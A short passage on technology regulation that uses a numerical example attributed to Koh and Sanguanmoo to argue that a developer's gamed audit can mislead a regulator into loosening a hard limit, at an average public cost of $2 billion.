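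A gamed audit can be worse than no audit if a regulator relies on it to allow more development. In the example of Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard limit, a test result raised the estimated chance that the technology is beneficial from 50% to 80%, which moved the limit from level 1 to level 4. If the developer would have obtained that result whether or not the technology was beneficial, the true chance is still 50%, and at level 4 the public loses $2 billion on average.
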